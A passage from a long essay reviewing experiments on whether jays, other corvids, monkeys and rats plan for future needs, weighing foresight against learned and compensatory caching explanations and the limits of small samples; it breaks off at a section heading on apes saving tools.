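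The birds had never had a bad result from the first tray, so bad results could not have weakened a habit of searching it. They must have combined what they remembered about the tray with what they had just learned about crickets. This is a modest form of model-based planning, because the jay predicts what it will find if it digs in a certain spot. But like the rats at the lever, it predicts only a few seconds ahead, to decide where to dig now.

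### Jays that stop storing bad food

Clayton and colleagues describe an experiment that tested whether a bad recovery changes what jays bury next time. The jays could bury as many wax worms and peanuts as they liked, and got the tray back four hours later on half the trials and about four days later on the others. The peanuts were always intact. Jays that always found fresh worms kept burying more worms than peanuts on nearly every trial. For a second group, the researchers replaced the buried worms with foul-tasting ones, which the birds spat out. After two trials these jays were burying fewer worms than peanuts, and by the fourth they had almost stopped burying worms. They still chose fresh worms over peanuts when offered both to eat, so they had not lost their taste for worms.

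A third group found its worms missing. These birds also nearly gave up on worms, but it took them five trials. Clayton and colleagues think this is because a missing worm could mean either that a thief took it or that the jay is digging in the wrong place.

Not all food-storing animals learn from losing their caches. In a 2005 study, rats kept storing food in places where it was always spoiled or gone when they returned, even when they had to wait only 45 minutes to find out.

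### The mnemonic association hypothesis

The jays changed what they stored to suit conditions hours or days ahead, which looks like planning. The delays are too long for ordinary reward and punishment, but these could still act through the birds' memory. According to the mnemonic association hypothesis, recovering a cache reminds the jay of making it, and the remembered act is then rewarded or punished. For example, a jay that digs up a worm remembers burying it. If the worm tastes foul, the jay associates the bad taste with burying it and is less inclined to bury the next worm.

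A made-up example shows how simple the learning can be. Suppose a jay's tendency to bury worms starts at 1 and its tendency to bury peanuts stays at 0.4. A foul worm counts as 0, and each recovery moves the tendency to bury worms halfway towards the result. After one bad recovery it is 0.5, still above peanuts. After two it is 0.25, below peanuts, and after four it is about 0.06. The jays behaved roughly like this, though the calculation includes no representation of a future meal. The bird acts as if it expected the worms to spoil, but only because of what happened on earlier occasions. This is model-free learning, with memory linking each act of caching to its later result. *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds* reproduces 28 experiments in simulation, using a more elaborate system in which memories of past caching guide learning.

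The first step has some physiological support. *What is the nature of cache memory in Parids?* (Smulders and Cheng, 2025) discusses recordings from the hippocampus, a brain region essential for remembering caches, in black-capped chickadees. When a chickadee makes a cache, a distinctive pattern of activity appears there, and a very similar pattern returns when the bird retrieves that cache. On current evidence, the pattern returns only once the bird has started to retrieve the food, which is when the hypothesis requires the reminder to occur. But nobody has shown that the taste of the food then changes the bird's readiness to cache, and chickadees are only distantly related to jays.

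The jays may instead have thought ahead. When burying food, a bird might recall that its last worms were foul, expect the same again and choose peanuts. Clayton and colleagues accept that their results fit either account. The accounts differ in whether the jay forms its preference at recovery or at caching. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change what the jay should expect at the next recovery without letting it experience a bad one first.

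### Moving food after another bird has watched

Scrub jays steal food from one another, and Clayton and colleagues think the jays' response to this is better evidence of foresight. In their experiments, a jay buried food either in private or while another jay watched, then recovered it in private three hours later. Jays that had stolen food before often moved their caches to new places, mainly after being watched, while jays that had never stolen hardly moved anything. The birds never had a chance to dig up the food they had moved, so no reward could have reinforced the behavior, either directly or through memory.

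One proposed explanation for why jays move their food after another bird has watched them is stress. Losing food or being watched might upset a jay and lead it to cache more. *Re-caching by Western Scrub-Jays (Aphelocoma californica) Cannot Be Attributed to Stress* reports that jays did not cache more after losing their caches, though they avoided the places where they had lost them. The same study confirmed that jays move more food after being watched.

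The experiments on moving food support foresight but are not decisive. Clayton and colleagues argue that the behaviour cannot be innate, because inexperienced birds don't do it. But some inherited behaviour appears only after certain experiences. Rats, for example, need to have carried things before they will build a nest. Similarly, stealing might make a jay treat any onlooker as a rival, which then triggers an inherited response. Related findings in Eurasian jays have also failed to replicate.

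### Storing without reward, and without regard to delay

A study published in 2007 found that scrub jays kept caching even when they never got anything back. If they stored food only because they foresaw eating it, they should have stopped. Scrub jays will even bury stones when they have no suitable food. This does not contradict the experiment with foul worms, because those birds still had good peanuts to bury, and they buried more of them. Scrub jays seem to inherit a strong urge to bury something, and experience seems to affect what they bury and where.

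Scrub jays also seem not to care how long they will have to wait to recover their food. Buried worms are more likely to spoil or be stolen during a longer wait, so a jay that plans ahead should prefer to bury them where it can get them back soon. Thom and Clayton (2014), in *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)*, gave eight jays three trays that came back after 1, 25 and 49 hours. Each tray's delay stayed the same for all eight trials. In the last three trials, the birds still buried about as many worms in the 49-hour tray as in the one-hour tray. In a second experiment with a single tray, jays buried an average of 5.2 worms when it came back after seven minutes and 5.0 when it came back after 26 hours.

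Thom and Clayton consider three explanations. First, even a seven-minute delay may be too long to matter to the birds, but they doubt this because jays in another experiment had stored what they would want three and a half hours later. Second, the birds may not have learned the delays, or may be unable to tell how far off a future event is. Third, they may know the delay and be indifferent to it, perhaps because they can plan only a short way ahead and otherwise rely on the urge to cache. A jay that can plan only a short way ahead could not foresee slow decay, and would have to rely on its memory when searching.

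With so few birds, the experiment could have missed a small preference. But the mnemonic association hypothesis predicts little or no preference. If recovering a worm reinforces the act of burying it, a worm dug up after 49 hours should do so about as much as one dug up after an hour, provided the jay still remembers burying it.

### An unexpected question

All of this assumes that jays remember particular events, and Zentall doubts that the experiments with worms and peanuts show that they do. People can know what happened, where and when without remembering the event itself, as many do with Congress adopting the Declaration of Independence in Philadelphia on 4 July 1776. They can also vividly remember meeting someone but not where or when. The jays had several rounds of training, so they could have learned to keep track of which food was where and whether it was still good without ever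 thinking back to burying it. Zentall wants animals to be tested with unexpected questions about something they had no reason to memorise, like asking people what they had for dinner last night.

Davies, Garcia-Pelegrin and Clayton (2024), in *Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) show episodic-like memory*, ran such a test with seven birds. The jays first learned to watch a person put a mealworm under one of four identical red cups and then to pick that cup, which they could identify only by its position. The researchers then used cups with different colours or patterns, but the birds could still choose correctly by position alone. Finally, the researchers hid worms under one cup, took the bird away for ten minutes, moved the cups to a new place in a new order and removed the worms, so that only the markings could identify the right cup. Each jay had three such trials with different kinds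 of marking, and the jays chose the right cup significantly more often than the 25% expected from guessing.

The researchers used a control task to check whether the jays had been studying the markings all along. They shuffled the cups out of the birds' sight and rewarded them for following the markings, but over five trials the jays kept going to the old position. That makes deliberate study unlikely, though seven birds are too few to rule it out. The test answers Zentall's main objection, but it is narrower than the experiments with worms because the birds had to remember for only ten minutes and had watched a person hide the food instead of hiding it themselves.

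### Does remembering imply foresight?

In people, memory for episodes and imagination of the future tend to fail together. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* describes Clive Wearing, who lost his hippocampus to a viral infection. He can still play the organ and conduct a choir, but he forgets events within seconds and cannot imagine his future. Brain scans show similar activity when healthy people remember the past and when they imagine the future.

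This is a good reason to look for foresight in jays, but not to assume that they have it. The evidence from patients suggests that people need remembered episodes to imagine future ones, but an animal might have such memories without being able to use them in this way. The bird hippocampus also lacks some of the connections to other brain areas that ours has, so a jay's memories may contain less. Under the mnemonic association hypothesis, a jay uses its memory of an episode every time it digs up a worm, and never looks ahead. Pigeons, which do not store food, can also answer unexpected questions. In one experiment that Zentall reviews, they correctly reported which side they had just pecked in more than 71 per cent of trials, when guessing would have given 50 per cent.

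## Overnight experiments: do jays store food for tomorrow's breakfast?

A jay that has never dug up food in a particular room can't have learned from digging there that the room is a good place to store food. In 2007 Caroline Raby, Nicola Clayton and colleagues at the University of Cambridge used this fact to test scrub jays for foresight. They taught the birds which room would have no breakfast, then gave them one evening to store food.

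Yong (2008), in *Bird-brained jays can plan for the future*, describes the set-up. Each cage had a middle room and a room at either end. In the evening, each of the eight jays ate powdered pine nuts, which it could not store, then went without food overnight. In the morning, the researchers shut it in one end room for two hours. One end room always had breakfast and the other never did. After three mornings in each room, the researchers gave the jay whole pine nuts one evening and put a tray of sand in each end room so it could bury them.

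On average, the jays put about 16.3 nuts in the no-breakfast room and 5.4 in the other. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in 50 (p = 0.02).

Storing nuts in the no-breakfast room made sense even if a jay didn't know which room it would be in the next day. The nuts would be useful whenever it next spent a morning there, while nuts in the other room would only add to a breakfast it was going to get anyway. Live Science's *Birds, Like Humans, Can Plan Ahead* describes the jays as visiting the rooms on alternate mornings, so a jay that had noticed the pattern could also have worked out which room came next.

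The jays had been hungry in one room and not in the other, so Raby considered whether a jay might store more wherever it has gone hungry, without expecting anything. In a second experiment, the jays got breakfast in both rooms, peanuts in one and dog kibble in the other. When they could store both foods, they put more of the peanuts in the kibble room and more of the kibble in the peanut room. Hunger in one room can't explain that, because they had eaten in both.

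### Why the jays had only one evening

The mnemonic association hypothesis could explain why jays stopped burying worms after digging up foul ones, because those jays had several rounds of storing and recovering food. It can't explain Raby's results, because recovery can reward storing nuts in the no-breakfast room only if a jay has already stored nuts there and later found them. Raby's jays had been given only powdered nuts until the evening they could first store nuts there, and the researchers counted the nuts they stored that evening. Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021) accept this argument in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays’ caching for the future*.

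Amodio and colleagues, who include Clayton, one of the original experimenters, say that the jays could store food only once. Zentall instead describes them as storing leftover food every night before going to one of the rooms. If they had done that, they would have had several mornings to find their stores and learn from them, and the experiment would show much less.

A single test does not rule out the influence of what a jay learned earlier in life. The bird may have learned long ago that spreading food around is useful, or it may have inherited a tendency to do so. Either way, it could combine this general habit with its memory of the two rooms and store the right food in the right place.

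### The compensatory caching hypothesis

The comparative psychologist Sara Shettleworth proposed one such explanation, the compensatory caching hypothesis, in which jays store a food where they have previously found less of it. A jay that remembers finding nuts in only one of two rooms stores nuts in the other, and a jay that remembers finding peanuts in one room stores kibble there. The hypothesis predicts the results of both experiments without requiring the jay to think about the next morning.

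There are good ecological reasons for this habit. Shettleworth points out that a raider may be after only one kind of food, so an animal that spreads each kind widely will lose less to it. A tree full of nuts also attracts other nut eaters. Amodio and colleagues mention a field study in which American crows never stored walnuts near the trees that bore them and sometimes carried them up to two kilometres.

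Amodio and colleagues suggest that the habit might come from weights the jay gives each place for each kind of food. The weights start out equal. When the jay finds a food in a place, that place's weight for the food drops, and the jay then stores more of the food in places with higher weights for it.

Suppose each breakfast lowers a room's weight by 30 per cent. After three breakfasts the weight is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, while the weight of the no-breakfast room is still 1. A jay that divides 21.7 nuts in proportion to these weights will put 16.2 in the no-breakfast room and 5.5 in the other, almost exactly as Raby's jays did. Because the 30 per cent was chosen to fit, the match is no evidence for the hypothesis, but it does mean that the size of the preference gives no reason to favour planning.

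Raby's experiments could not distinguish between the two hypotheses because each room was the same every morning. The food a jay had found least often in a room was therefore also the food it should expect to lack there in future.

### Three rooms and two cycles

Amodio and colleagues found a way to separate the influence of past experience from planning for the future. They gave Eurasian jays, which live largely on stored acorns, three rooms on a three-day cycle. A jay might visit room A on the first day, B on the second, C on the third and A again on the fourth. The food alternated daily between peanuts and macadamia nuts.

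A jay returned to each room every three days and, because three is odd, always found a different food from last time. Over nine days it found one food twice in each room and the other once, and the food it had found once was due next. A jay that makes up for past shortages should therefore store in each room the food it has found there once, whereas a jay that plans should store the food it has found there twice, because that food will be missing on its next visit.

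The schedule of one male, Caracas, shows how this works. He had peanuts on odd days and macadamias on even days.

| Room | What Caracas found there | Next visit | Should store if compensating | Should store if planning | What he stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Day 1 peanuts, day 4 macadamias, day 7 peanuts | Day 10, macadamias | Macadamias | Peanuts | 8 peanuts |
| B | Day 2 macadamias, day 5 peanuts, day 8 macadamias | Day 11, peanuts | Peanuts | Macadamias | 11 peanuts |
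| C | Day 3 peanuts, day 6 macadamias, day 9 peanuts | Day 12, macadamias | Macadamias | Peanuts | 9 peanuts |

A jay that planned only one day ahead would have stored peanuts in A and nothing elsewhere, so Amodio and colleagues also tested for that kind of planning.

The food was again powder during the nine days. About three hours after the last visit, each jay had 15 minutes with 25 peanuts, 25 macadamia halves and a tray of sand in every room. Caracas stored 28 peanuts, spread them fairly evenly and left the macadamias alone. He seems to have preferred peanuts and not cared where he put them.

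Nine jays began the first experiment and six reached the test. Those six stored 62 items in total. One jay, Caracas, stored 28 of them, while another stored a single peanut and a third stored nothing.

Amodio and colleagues then compared 13 statistical models of how the birds might have distributed their food. They calculated each model's posterior probability, which measures how well it accounts for the data relative to the others. The 13 probabilities add up to 1. A model in which each bird had its own food preferences but ignored the rooms had a probability of 0.997, compared with 0.0014 for the best planning model and 0.00001 for the best compensatory model.

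Planning did better than compensation there only because of one bird, Lisbon. He stored seven items, all where a planner would have put them. If he had chosen the food and room at random, independently for each item, that would happen once in 128 times. However, five of the seven were macadamias in the same room, and a jay that has buried one nut in a tray may well bury the next few beside it. When Amodio and colleagues left Lisbon out, compensation came out slightly ahead of planning, and both stayed far behind the model that ignored the rooms.

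The figure of 0.997 does not mean that jays almost certainly pay no attention to rooms. The planning and compensatory models allowed for preferences of every strength, from trivial to total, so a simpler model with no preference could have scored higher even if the birds had a slight one.

### An easier version

Perhaps the jays found it too hard to keep track of two foods in three rooms. A year later Amodio and colleagues ran a second experiment, in which each bird had only its favourite food and found either a full bowl or an empty one. They registered their predictions and analysis before the first visit to the rooms, so they had less room to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. Six birds completed this experiment too, five of them from the first.

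The cycles were the same as before. A female called Rome, for example, found the bowls in rooms A and C empty, then full, then empty, so they were due to be full next. The bowl in B had been full, then empty, then full, so it was due to be empty. A jay that compensated would favour A and C, where Rome had found less food, while one that planned would favour B. Rome stored 6 nuts in A, 3 in B and 7 in C.

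The even-storing hypothesis again had the highest posterior probability, 0.72, but its lead was smaller than before. Compensation had 0.16 and planning 0.002. The data therefore favoured even storing over compensation by only 4.5 to 1, which is weak evidence, and compensation over planning by 80 to 1.

I would not read much into that lead for compensation, someone might say, and the individual birds bear this out.

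The three jays whose stores at least roughly fitted compensation had all found an empty bowl on the first day, and one of them stored only two nuts. The three that began with a full bowl spread their nuts almost evenly, although compensation predicts that they would show a preference too.

### What the second experiment could have detected

Quito, a female who stored nothing in the first experiment, stored 25 nuts in the second, more than any other bird. She had found food twice in A, once in B and twice in C, and the bowls in A and C were due to be empty on her next visits.

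If she planned, and preferred by three to one the rooms where she expected no food, as Raby's jays did, she would have put 10 or 11 nuts each in A and C, and 3 or 4 in B. If she instead compensated, with each find lowering a room's weight by 30 per cent, the weights would be 0.49 for A and C and 0.7 for B, and she would have put about 7 nuts each in A and C, and 10 in B. She actually stored 9 in A, 8 in B and 8 in C.

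If jays plan as strongly as the 2007 result suggests, it should have been visible in Quito's nuts. Compensation would be much harder to see, because the rooms differed by only one find, compared with three in Raby's experiment. A bird with fewer nuts than Quito would reveal even less. The experiment therefore tests strong planning reasonably well, but it is a poor test of the kind of compensation that would explain Raby's results. Because each bird had a single test and jays vary a lot in how they store, Amodio and colleagues conclude only that very large effects of either kind are unlikely.

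### Was the test fair to the jays?

Raby's jays lived in pairs in small cages, and only the bird under test could enter the rooms. The Eurasian jays lived as a group in a large aviary, took turns in the same three rooms, and could see one another going in. Amodio and colleagues say this difference might matter. It could easily have encouraged the jays to store food evenly across the rooms, because a jay that has seen its rivals visit all three has no safe room to favour.

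The changing food supply may also have been unnatural. Acorns in an oak wood do not appear and disappear every other day, so a wild jay would rarely need to follow such a pattern. To plan correctly, a bird had to combine the cycle of the rooms with the cycle of the food, which many people would find difficult without writing it down. To compensate, it only needed to remember roughly what it had found in each place. The difficulty of the task is therefore a better explanation for the birds' failure to plan than for their failure to compensate.

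Raby's jays spent two hours in a room after a night without food, so missing breakfast was a hardship. The Eurasian jays' visits were also short, at 15 minutes, and followed only about an hour and a half without their usual food, which they could eat freely outside the tests. Even a jay with excellent foresight might have seen no reason to store food for a 15-minute visit. Amodio and colleagues kept the visits short so that the birds would keep taking part, and they acknowledge that three short visits to each room may have been too few for the birds to learn what was in each one.

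The birds had also known the indoor rooms since 2007 and had eaten many kinds of food there. This seems less important, because the arrangement of the three test rooms was new to them and the birds in the earlier experiments also had prior experience.

These replies are plausible, but they show how vague both hypotheses are. Neither specifies how many places a jay can keep track of, how long it needs to learn about them or how quickly new experience replaces old. Without such limits, a supporter of either hypothesis can blame any failure on the task being too hard. Amodio and colleagues think researchers should probably work out these details before running more experiments.

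### Canada jays did the opposite

Robert Martin and colleagues went back to Raby's simpler procedure with another species, the Canada jay, which lives all year in the northern forests of North America. It depends on stored food both to survive the winter and to feed its young, so it seems a good candidate for a jay that plans its stores.

*No evidence for future planning in Canada Jays (Perisoreus canadensis)* (2021) reports that the birds stored food where it was usually available, the reverse of what the scrub jays had done. Neither planning nor compensation easily explains this result, because both predict more storing in the room without food. A simpler association might explain it. A jay that comes to like a place where it regularly eats may spend more time and store more food there.

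In *Food Caching Decisions in Canada Jays (Perisoreus canadensis)*, Martin found that captive birds chose conifers as storage sites, protected food differently depending on the risk of theft, and controlled the mix of nutrients they stored. They failed only when they had to provide for a shortage in the near future. A bird that stores food in autumn for the winter may have little use for overnight planning, so their failure is weaker evidence about scrub jays than a failure by scrub jays would be. But it shows that an animal can store food very competently without passing Raby's test.

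### How much can six birds show?

*Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds* offers another explanation of the Canada jay result. Brea, Clayton and Gerstner's simulated jays also often failed to repeat a published finding.

Only about half of the simulated experiments reproduced the significance of the main results when they used as many birds as the real experiments. With ten times as many birds, 85 to 90 per cent did. Martin and colleagues tested six Canada jays, which may have been too few.

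The arithmetic supports this worry. Researchers often analyse such small groups with Wilcoxon's signed-rank test, which takes account of how many birds lean each way and how strongly. With six birds, the result is significant at the usual 5 per cent level only if all six lean the same way. When there is no real preference, that happens in 2 cases out of 64, or about 3 per cent of the time. If even one bird leans slightly the other way, the figure rises to about 6 per cent and the result is no longer significant. If the preference is real and each jay has an 80 per cent chance of showing it on the day, all six will show it only 26 per cent of the time (0.8⁶), so about three experiments in four would miss it.

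However, if Canada jays really prefer the room without food, a sample of six birds might not show this clearly, but it should not often show a preference for the other room. The small sample therefore weakens the Canada jay result, but the result still does not support planning.

Small samples are a problem throughout this research. In *Little evidence that Eurasian jays protect their caches*, for example, seven jays could hide food either in or out of another jay's view. Whether the food was the same as the watcher's or different did not significantly affect their choice (p = 0.21). This result does not support the idea that jays take account of what a rival wants, but with only seven birds it is weak evidence against it.

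The same caution applies to successes. Small experiments that reach significance tend to be those in which chance has exaggerated the effect, and journals have traditionally been more willing to publish them. The real preference of Raby's jays for the no-breakfast room may be much weaker than three to one, which would make it less surprising that the Eurasian jays stored food evenly.

### The missing repeat with scrub jays

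Amodio and colleagues called for repeats of their own experiments with Eurasian jays and of Raby's with scrub jays. Repeating Raby's would be especially useful, because a failure in a different species, or with a different procedure, cannot show that the original result was a fluke. No such repeat appears to have settled the question. The review *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* still relies on the 2007 experiments for scrub jays and contrasts them with the Canada jay failure. Zentall, who is strict about what counts as memory for an event, cites the 2007 result as evidence for planning and mentions neither of the 2021 studies.

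The 2007 experiments are still decent evidence that scrub jays can use what they know about a place to decide what to store there, before they have learned to do so by recovering food. They are much weaker evidence that the jays imagine the next morning, since a habit of evening out the food supply between places would produce the same stores. The later studies give no good reason to favor planning over that habit as the explanation, and they suggest that neither is shared by all jays.

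More birds would help, and so would more tests of each bird, which Amodio and colleagues also recommend. But a jay that recovers its food between tests can learn from the results, which would remove the advantage of Raby's single evening. Scrub jays keep storing food even when they never get any back, so researchers could test the same jay on many evenings. They would remove the nuts each time and keep the bird out of the rooms while the trays are there, so that it never discovers what happened to its stores.

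## Satiety experiments: do jays store what they will want later?

The scrub jays in the overnight experiments were full when they stored food for a morning when they would be hungry, and the review *Time in mind* counts this as evidence against the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis. But any squirrel that buries nuts when it is full does much the same. A more direct test needs an animal that wants one thing now and will want a different thing later, so that the experimenter can see which want it stores food for.

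Specific satiety makes such a test possible. A jay that has just eaten its fill of peanuts loses interest in them for a while but will still eat dog kibble. An experimenter can therefore fill a jay up on powdered peanuts, which it can't store, and then let it bury whole peanuts and pieces of kibble. Before the jay gets its stores back, the experimenter fills it up on kibble, so it wants kibble when it buries the food but peanuts when it digs the food up.

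An inherited urge to store food could lead the jay to bury something, but it could hardly explain why the jay chooses peanuts, because the food it wants in the afternoon depends on what a person feeds it at lunch. The jay's ancestors never faced that problem.

The method works only if the birds lose their appetite for the food, so researchers have to check each bird. Before their first three-room experiment, Amodio and colleagues gave each Eurasian jay 15 minutes with 50 grams of one powdered nut, then offered it 50 whole peanuts and 50 macadamia halves. On another day they did the same with the other powder. Two of the nine jays failed the check because they never ate both kinds of nut, even at a second attempt.

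Thom and Clayton (2015), in *Route-planning and the comparative study of future-thinking*, explain why acting against a present appetite became the gold standard in research on animal planning. If an animal can experience a future scene in its mind, the appetites it would have in that scene should influence what it does now. But a jay that stores the food it will want later may have done so without imagining anything, even though its behavior is enough to refute the hypothesis that animals can't act on a future appetite.

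### Scrub jays that changed their minds

Sérgio Correia, Anthony Dickinson and Nicola Clayton published a test of this kind with scrub jays in 2007. They compared two groups of jays that could store peanuts and kibble and recover them later. Some of the birds filled up on peanuts first.

| Group | Food given before storing | Food given before recovery | Wants while storing | Will want at recovery |
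|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same food | Peanuts | Peanuts | Kibble | Kibble |
| Different food | Peanuts | Kibble | Kibble | Peanuts |

Jays in the first group should want the same food now and later, so a jay that acts only on its current appetite should store the same food as a jay that plans. In the second group, the two kinds of jay should store different foods.

On the first trial the jays stored less of the food they had just filled up on, as scrub jays had done in earlier work. Thom and Clayton report in their paper on storage delays that on the second and third trials, the birds whose appetite was going to change switched to storing the food they would want when they retrieved it. They did this even though they had just eaten plenty of that food and presumably wanted the other one more.

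A jay that stores whatever it feels like eating would have kept storing as it did on the first trial. So if the switch was real, something other than present appetite must have influenced the later trials.

### Did the jays store more of the right food?

Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis objected that the jays did not prefer the food that would become more desirable, according to Pennartz, Farisco and Evers (2019) in *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*.

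The objection matters because one food's share of the stores can rise when the jay stores more of it or when the jay stores less of the other food. Suppose a jay stores three peanuts and eight pieces of kibble on the first trial, and three peanuts and two pieces of kibble on the second. (These numbers are invented.) The share of peanuts has risen from 27 to 60 per cent, but the jay has stored the same number of peanuts. A person who expects to crave peanuts this afternoon ought to store more of them, whereas the jay's change could come merely from a weaker desire to store kibble, which requires no expectation about the future.

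Still, it would make sense for a jay that knew it would not want kibble later to store less of it, and if the jay already had enough peanuts, it might not bother to store more of them. The objection therefore weakens the claim that the jays were storing what they would want later, but they may still have foreseen that they would not want kibble.

### What the first recovery could have taught them

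A bigger problem is that the jays switched only after they had dug up their first stores. By then, each bird in the second group had found kibble when it had already eaten its fill of it. Under the mnemonic association hypothesis, finding unwanted kibble would remind a jay of burying it and make the jay less likely to bury kibble again. Amodio and colleagues accept that the jays may have repeated on the second and third trials what had been rewarded at the first recovery.

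A small calculation shows that one recovery could be enough. Suppose a jay's readiness to store a food is its present appetite for that food multiplied by a learned value, and both learned values start at 1. The jay has just eaten peanuts, so its appetite is 0.6 for peanuts and 1 for kibble, and on the first trial it favours kibble by 1 to 0.6. At recovery it is full of kibble, so the kibble is worth 0 to it and the peanuts are worth 1. Each learned value moves halfway towards the food's worth at recovery, so the value for kibble falls to 0.5 and the value for peanuts stays at 1.

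On the second trial, after another meal of peanuts, the jay's readiness is 0.6 for peanuts and 0.5 for kibble, so it has switched to peanuts. By the third trial it is 0.6 against 0.25. The jay never looks ahead, and its readiness to store peanuts never rises. Suddendorf and Corballis's objection would suggest this same pattern. The numbers are chosen to make the switch come early, and slower learning would delay it.

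But the late switch isn't evidence against foresight either. Before the first recovery, the jays couldn't have known that someone was about to fill them up on kibble. A person in their position would also have stored the wrong food on the first trial and the right one on the second. The first recovery gave the birds both the information they needed to plan and the reward and disappointment they needed to learn without planning, so the design can't separate the two explanations.

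Clayton's interpretation of the result has changed. In 2014 she and Thom argued that if predicted appetites control what a jay stores, the jay must represent the consequences of storing. That is true, but the dispute is over whether predicted appetites did control what the jays stored. By 2021, in the paper with Amodio, she treated learning at recovery as an alternative explanation that researchers still had to test.

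### Eurasian jays with two future needs

Lucy Cheke, who worked with Clayton, saw another weakness. In *Clever Eurasian jays plan for the future* (2011), a BBC Nature report, she explained that the scrub jays might have worked out which foods stored well. To a jay that is full of kibble, stored kibble may seem to have gone off. A bird that drew this conclusion would stop storing kibble without knowing that its appetite would change.

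In an experiment published in 2012, Cheke and Clayton gave Eurasian jays two future needs at once. The birds stored two foods, A and B, in two trays. Each jay got the first tray back after eating its fill of A, and the second after eating its fill of B. To have the food it would want each time, the jay had to store B in the first tray and A in the second, whatever it felt like eating while storing.

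A jay that has just eaten A and follows its present appetite will put B in both trays, while one that has concluded that B keeps badly will put A in both. Neither rule produces the right answer, but Thom and Clayton report that the jays stored for both future states. Each bird experienced all the conditions, whereas Correia and colleagues had compared different birds, so differences between individuals are less of a concern.

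This rules out the idea that the jays had only learned which food keeps. It also partly answers Suddendorf and Corballis, because a general loss of interest in one food can't explain why a bird puts that food in one tray and not in the other. However, a jay could still learn separately about each combination of food and tray. In the calculation above, the learned value of B would fall only for the tray where B had been a disappointment, and after one recovery the jay would start dividing its food correctly. Amodio and colleagues likewise argue that these jays, too, could have repeated what had worked the first time.

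The other difficulty is the small number of birds, four adults according to the BBC report. If each jay is equally likely to lean either way, all four will lean the predicted way by chance in 1 of 16 experiments, so a count of birds alone can't reach the usual 5 per cent significance level. Any stronger statistical claim has to rely on repeated trials or on the many items each bird stored, which, like Lisbon's macadamias, may not be independent choices.

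*Dimensions of corvid consciousness* nevertheless cites the 2012 experiment as evidence that Eurasian jays can plan for needs that contradict their current ones. That conclusion seems too strong for a study that tested four birds and left a question about learning open. The study is better evidence than the 2007 experiment that jays can keep track of which food they will want in each place, but its evidence that they do so by looking ahead is about as weak.

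### Dates, thirst and monkeys

Appetite for a particular food is a rather mild need. Naqshbandi and Roberts (2006), in *Anticipation of future events in squirrel monkeys (Saimiri sciureus) and rats*, used thirst instead, with animals that don't depend on food stores as jays do. They removed the water bottle of an animal that was not thirsty and let it choose between a small and a large amount of food. Eating the food made the animal thirsty, and they returned the water sooner if it had chosen the small amount.

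According to The New York Times, the squirrel monkeys chose between one piece of date and four. They got their water back half an hour after taking one piece, but three hours after taking four. They normally took four pieces, but learned to take one. When the researchers stopped withholding water, the monkeys went back to taking four. Rats kept choosing the larger amount.

The return to four pieces shows that the monkeys had not simply grown tired of dates. But there were only two monkeys, and they had learned their preference over repeated trials. A monkey that has eaten four salty or sugary mouthfuls and then gone three hours without water has good reason to avoid that choice next time. Thirst also starts building soon after the meal, so the delay between the choice and its effect may be fairly short, which would make the link easier to learn.

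Paxton and Hampton (2009), in *Tests of planning and the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis in rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta)*, tried the same method with rhesus macaques, but the macaques did not change their choices to avoid later thirst. In four further experiments, the researchers altered the procedure to find out why. They found that macaques that weren't thirsty would act to relieve a future thirst only when the outcome followed soon after the choice.

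Paxton and Hampton conclude that the macaques had trouble connecting an action with a result that came much later, which is a familiar limit on learning by reward. Their success at short delays conflicts with a strict reading of the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, which predicts failure at any delay. But if success depends on a short delay, it probably reflects ordinary learning rather than foresight, and the two squirrel monkeys may only have been better at learning across longer delays.

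Macaques can adjust to a later meal in other circumstances. *GLP-1 receptor agonist exenatide uncouples food intake from hedonic and anticipatory regulation*, a 2024 study of an appetite drug, describes monkeys that worked for pellets in two sessions a day, on a schedule that changed every week. On Monday they did not know what food the second session would offer. From Tuesday on, they ate much less in the first session if tastier pellets were coming in the second. One day's experience was enough, as one recovery was for the jays, and it is again unclear whether the animals were predicting or had learned from the day before.

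### A test with no earlier recovery to learn from

To avoid this doubt, an experimenter has to let the animal learn about its future appetite before it first faces the choice. Stewart (2010), in *A Test of Future Planning Ability in the Rat*, came close to such a design. Her rats learned to expect a glut of pellets of one flavour. She then gave them a surprise choice between that flavour and another just before the glut. Rats that anticipated the glut should have eaten more of the other flavour, but there was no significant difference. When she offered the choice regularly, the rats ate more of the flavour they were about to get, the opposite of what we would expect if they were planning.

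The surprise choice would also be worth trying with jays. Suppose the birds first learn, with no tray present, that a blue light in the morning means a glut of powdered macadamias at midday and a yellow light means a glut of powdered peanuts. They see both lights equally often, so they have equal experience of both nuts. On separate days, with no light and no glut, they store both nuts in the morning and recover them early in the afternoon, so they have always wanted the nuts they recovered.

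Then, on a single morning, one of the lights comes on while the jay is storing. If the light is blue, a jay that plans should store mainly peanuts. A jay that has only learned from its recoveries has no reason to treat this morning differently, because it has never dug up a macadamia while sated on them. A jay that stores to make up for past shortages should show no preference either.

The blue light might simply make the jay want macadamias less while it is storing food. A second group of jays would test for this by always recovering their stores before midday, so that the glut comes too late to reduce their appetite for the stored nuts. If those birds also avoid storing macadamias, foresight is not the reason.

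The test needs many more birds than anyone has used, because each jay can take it only once. If every jay in the first group has an 80 per cent chance of storing mainly the right nut, a group of 20 has about an 80 per cent chance of including at least 15 that do so, the fewest that would be significant at the 5 per cent level. A second group of the same size brings the total to 40 jays, ten times as many as Cheke and Clayton had.

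## Tool-saving and exchange experiments with apes, ravens and crows

Experiments on saving tools and tokens avoid much of the difficulty of separating foresight from instinct. A sceptic can attribute any food storing by jays to an inherited urge and a little learning. Great apes, however, don't hoard food, and no known instinct leads apes or ravens to save tools or tokens. Keeping a stick or a bottle cap overnight also brings no benefit until the animal has something to poke with the stick or someone to trade with for the cap.

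The basic design goes back to Wolfgang Köhler. According to *Great apes can defer exchange* (Osvath and Persson, 2013), Köhler's chimpanzees could always see the reward they were working for, and he thought preparing for something out of sight would be a greater achievement. He proposed putting a reward in one room and the means of getting it in another, then letting the animal into the rooms at different times.

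### Apes that kept a tool overnight

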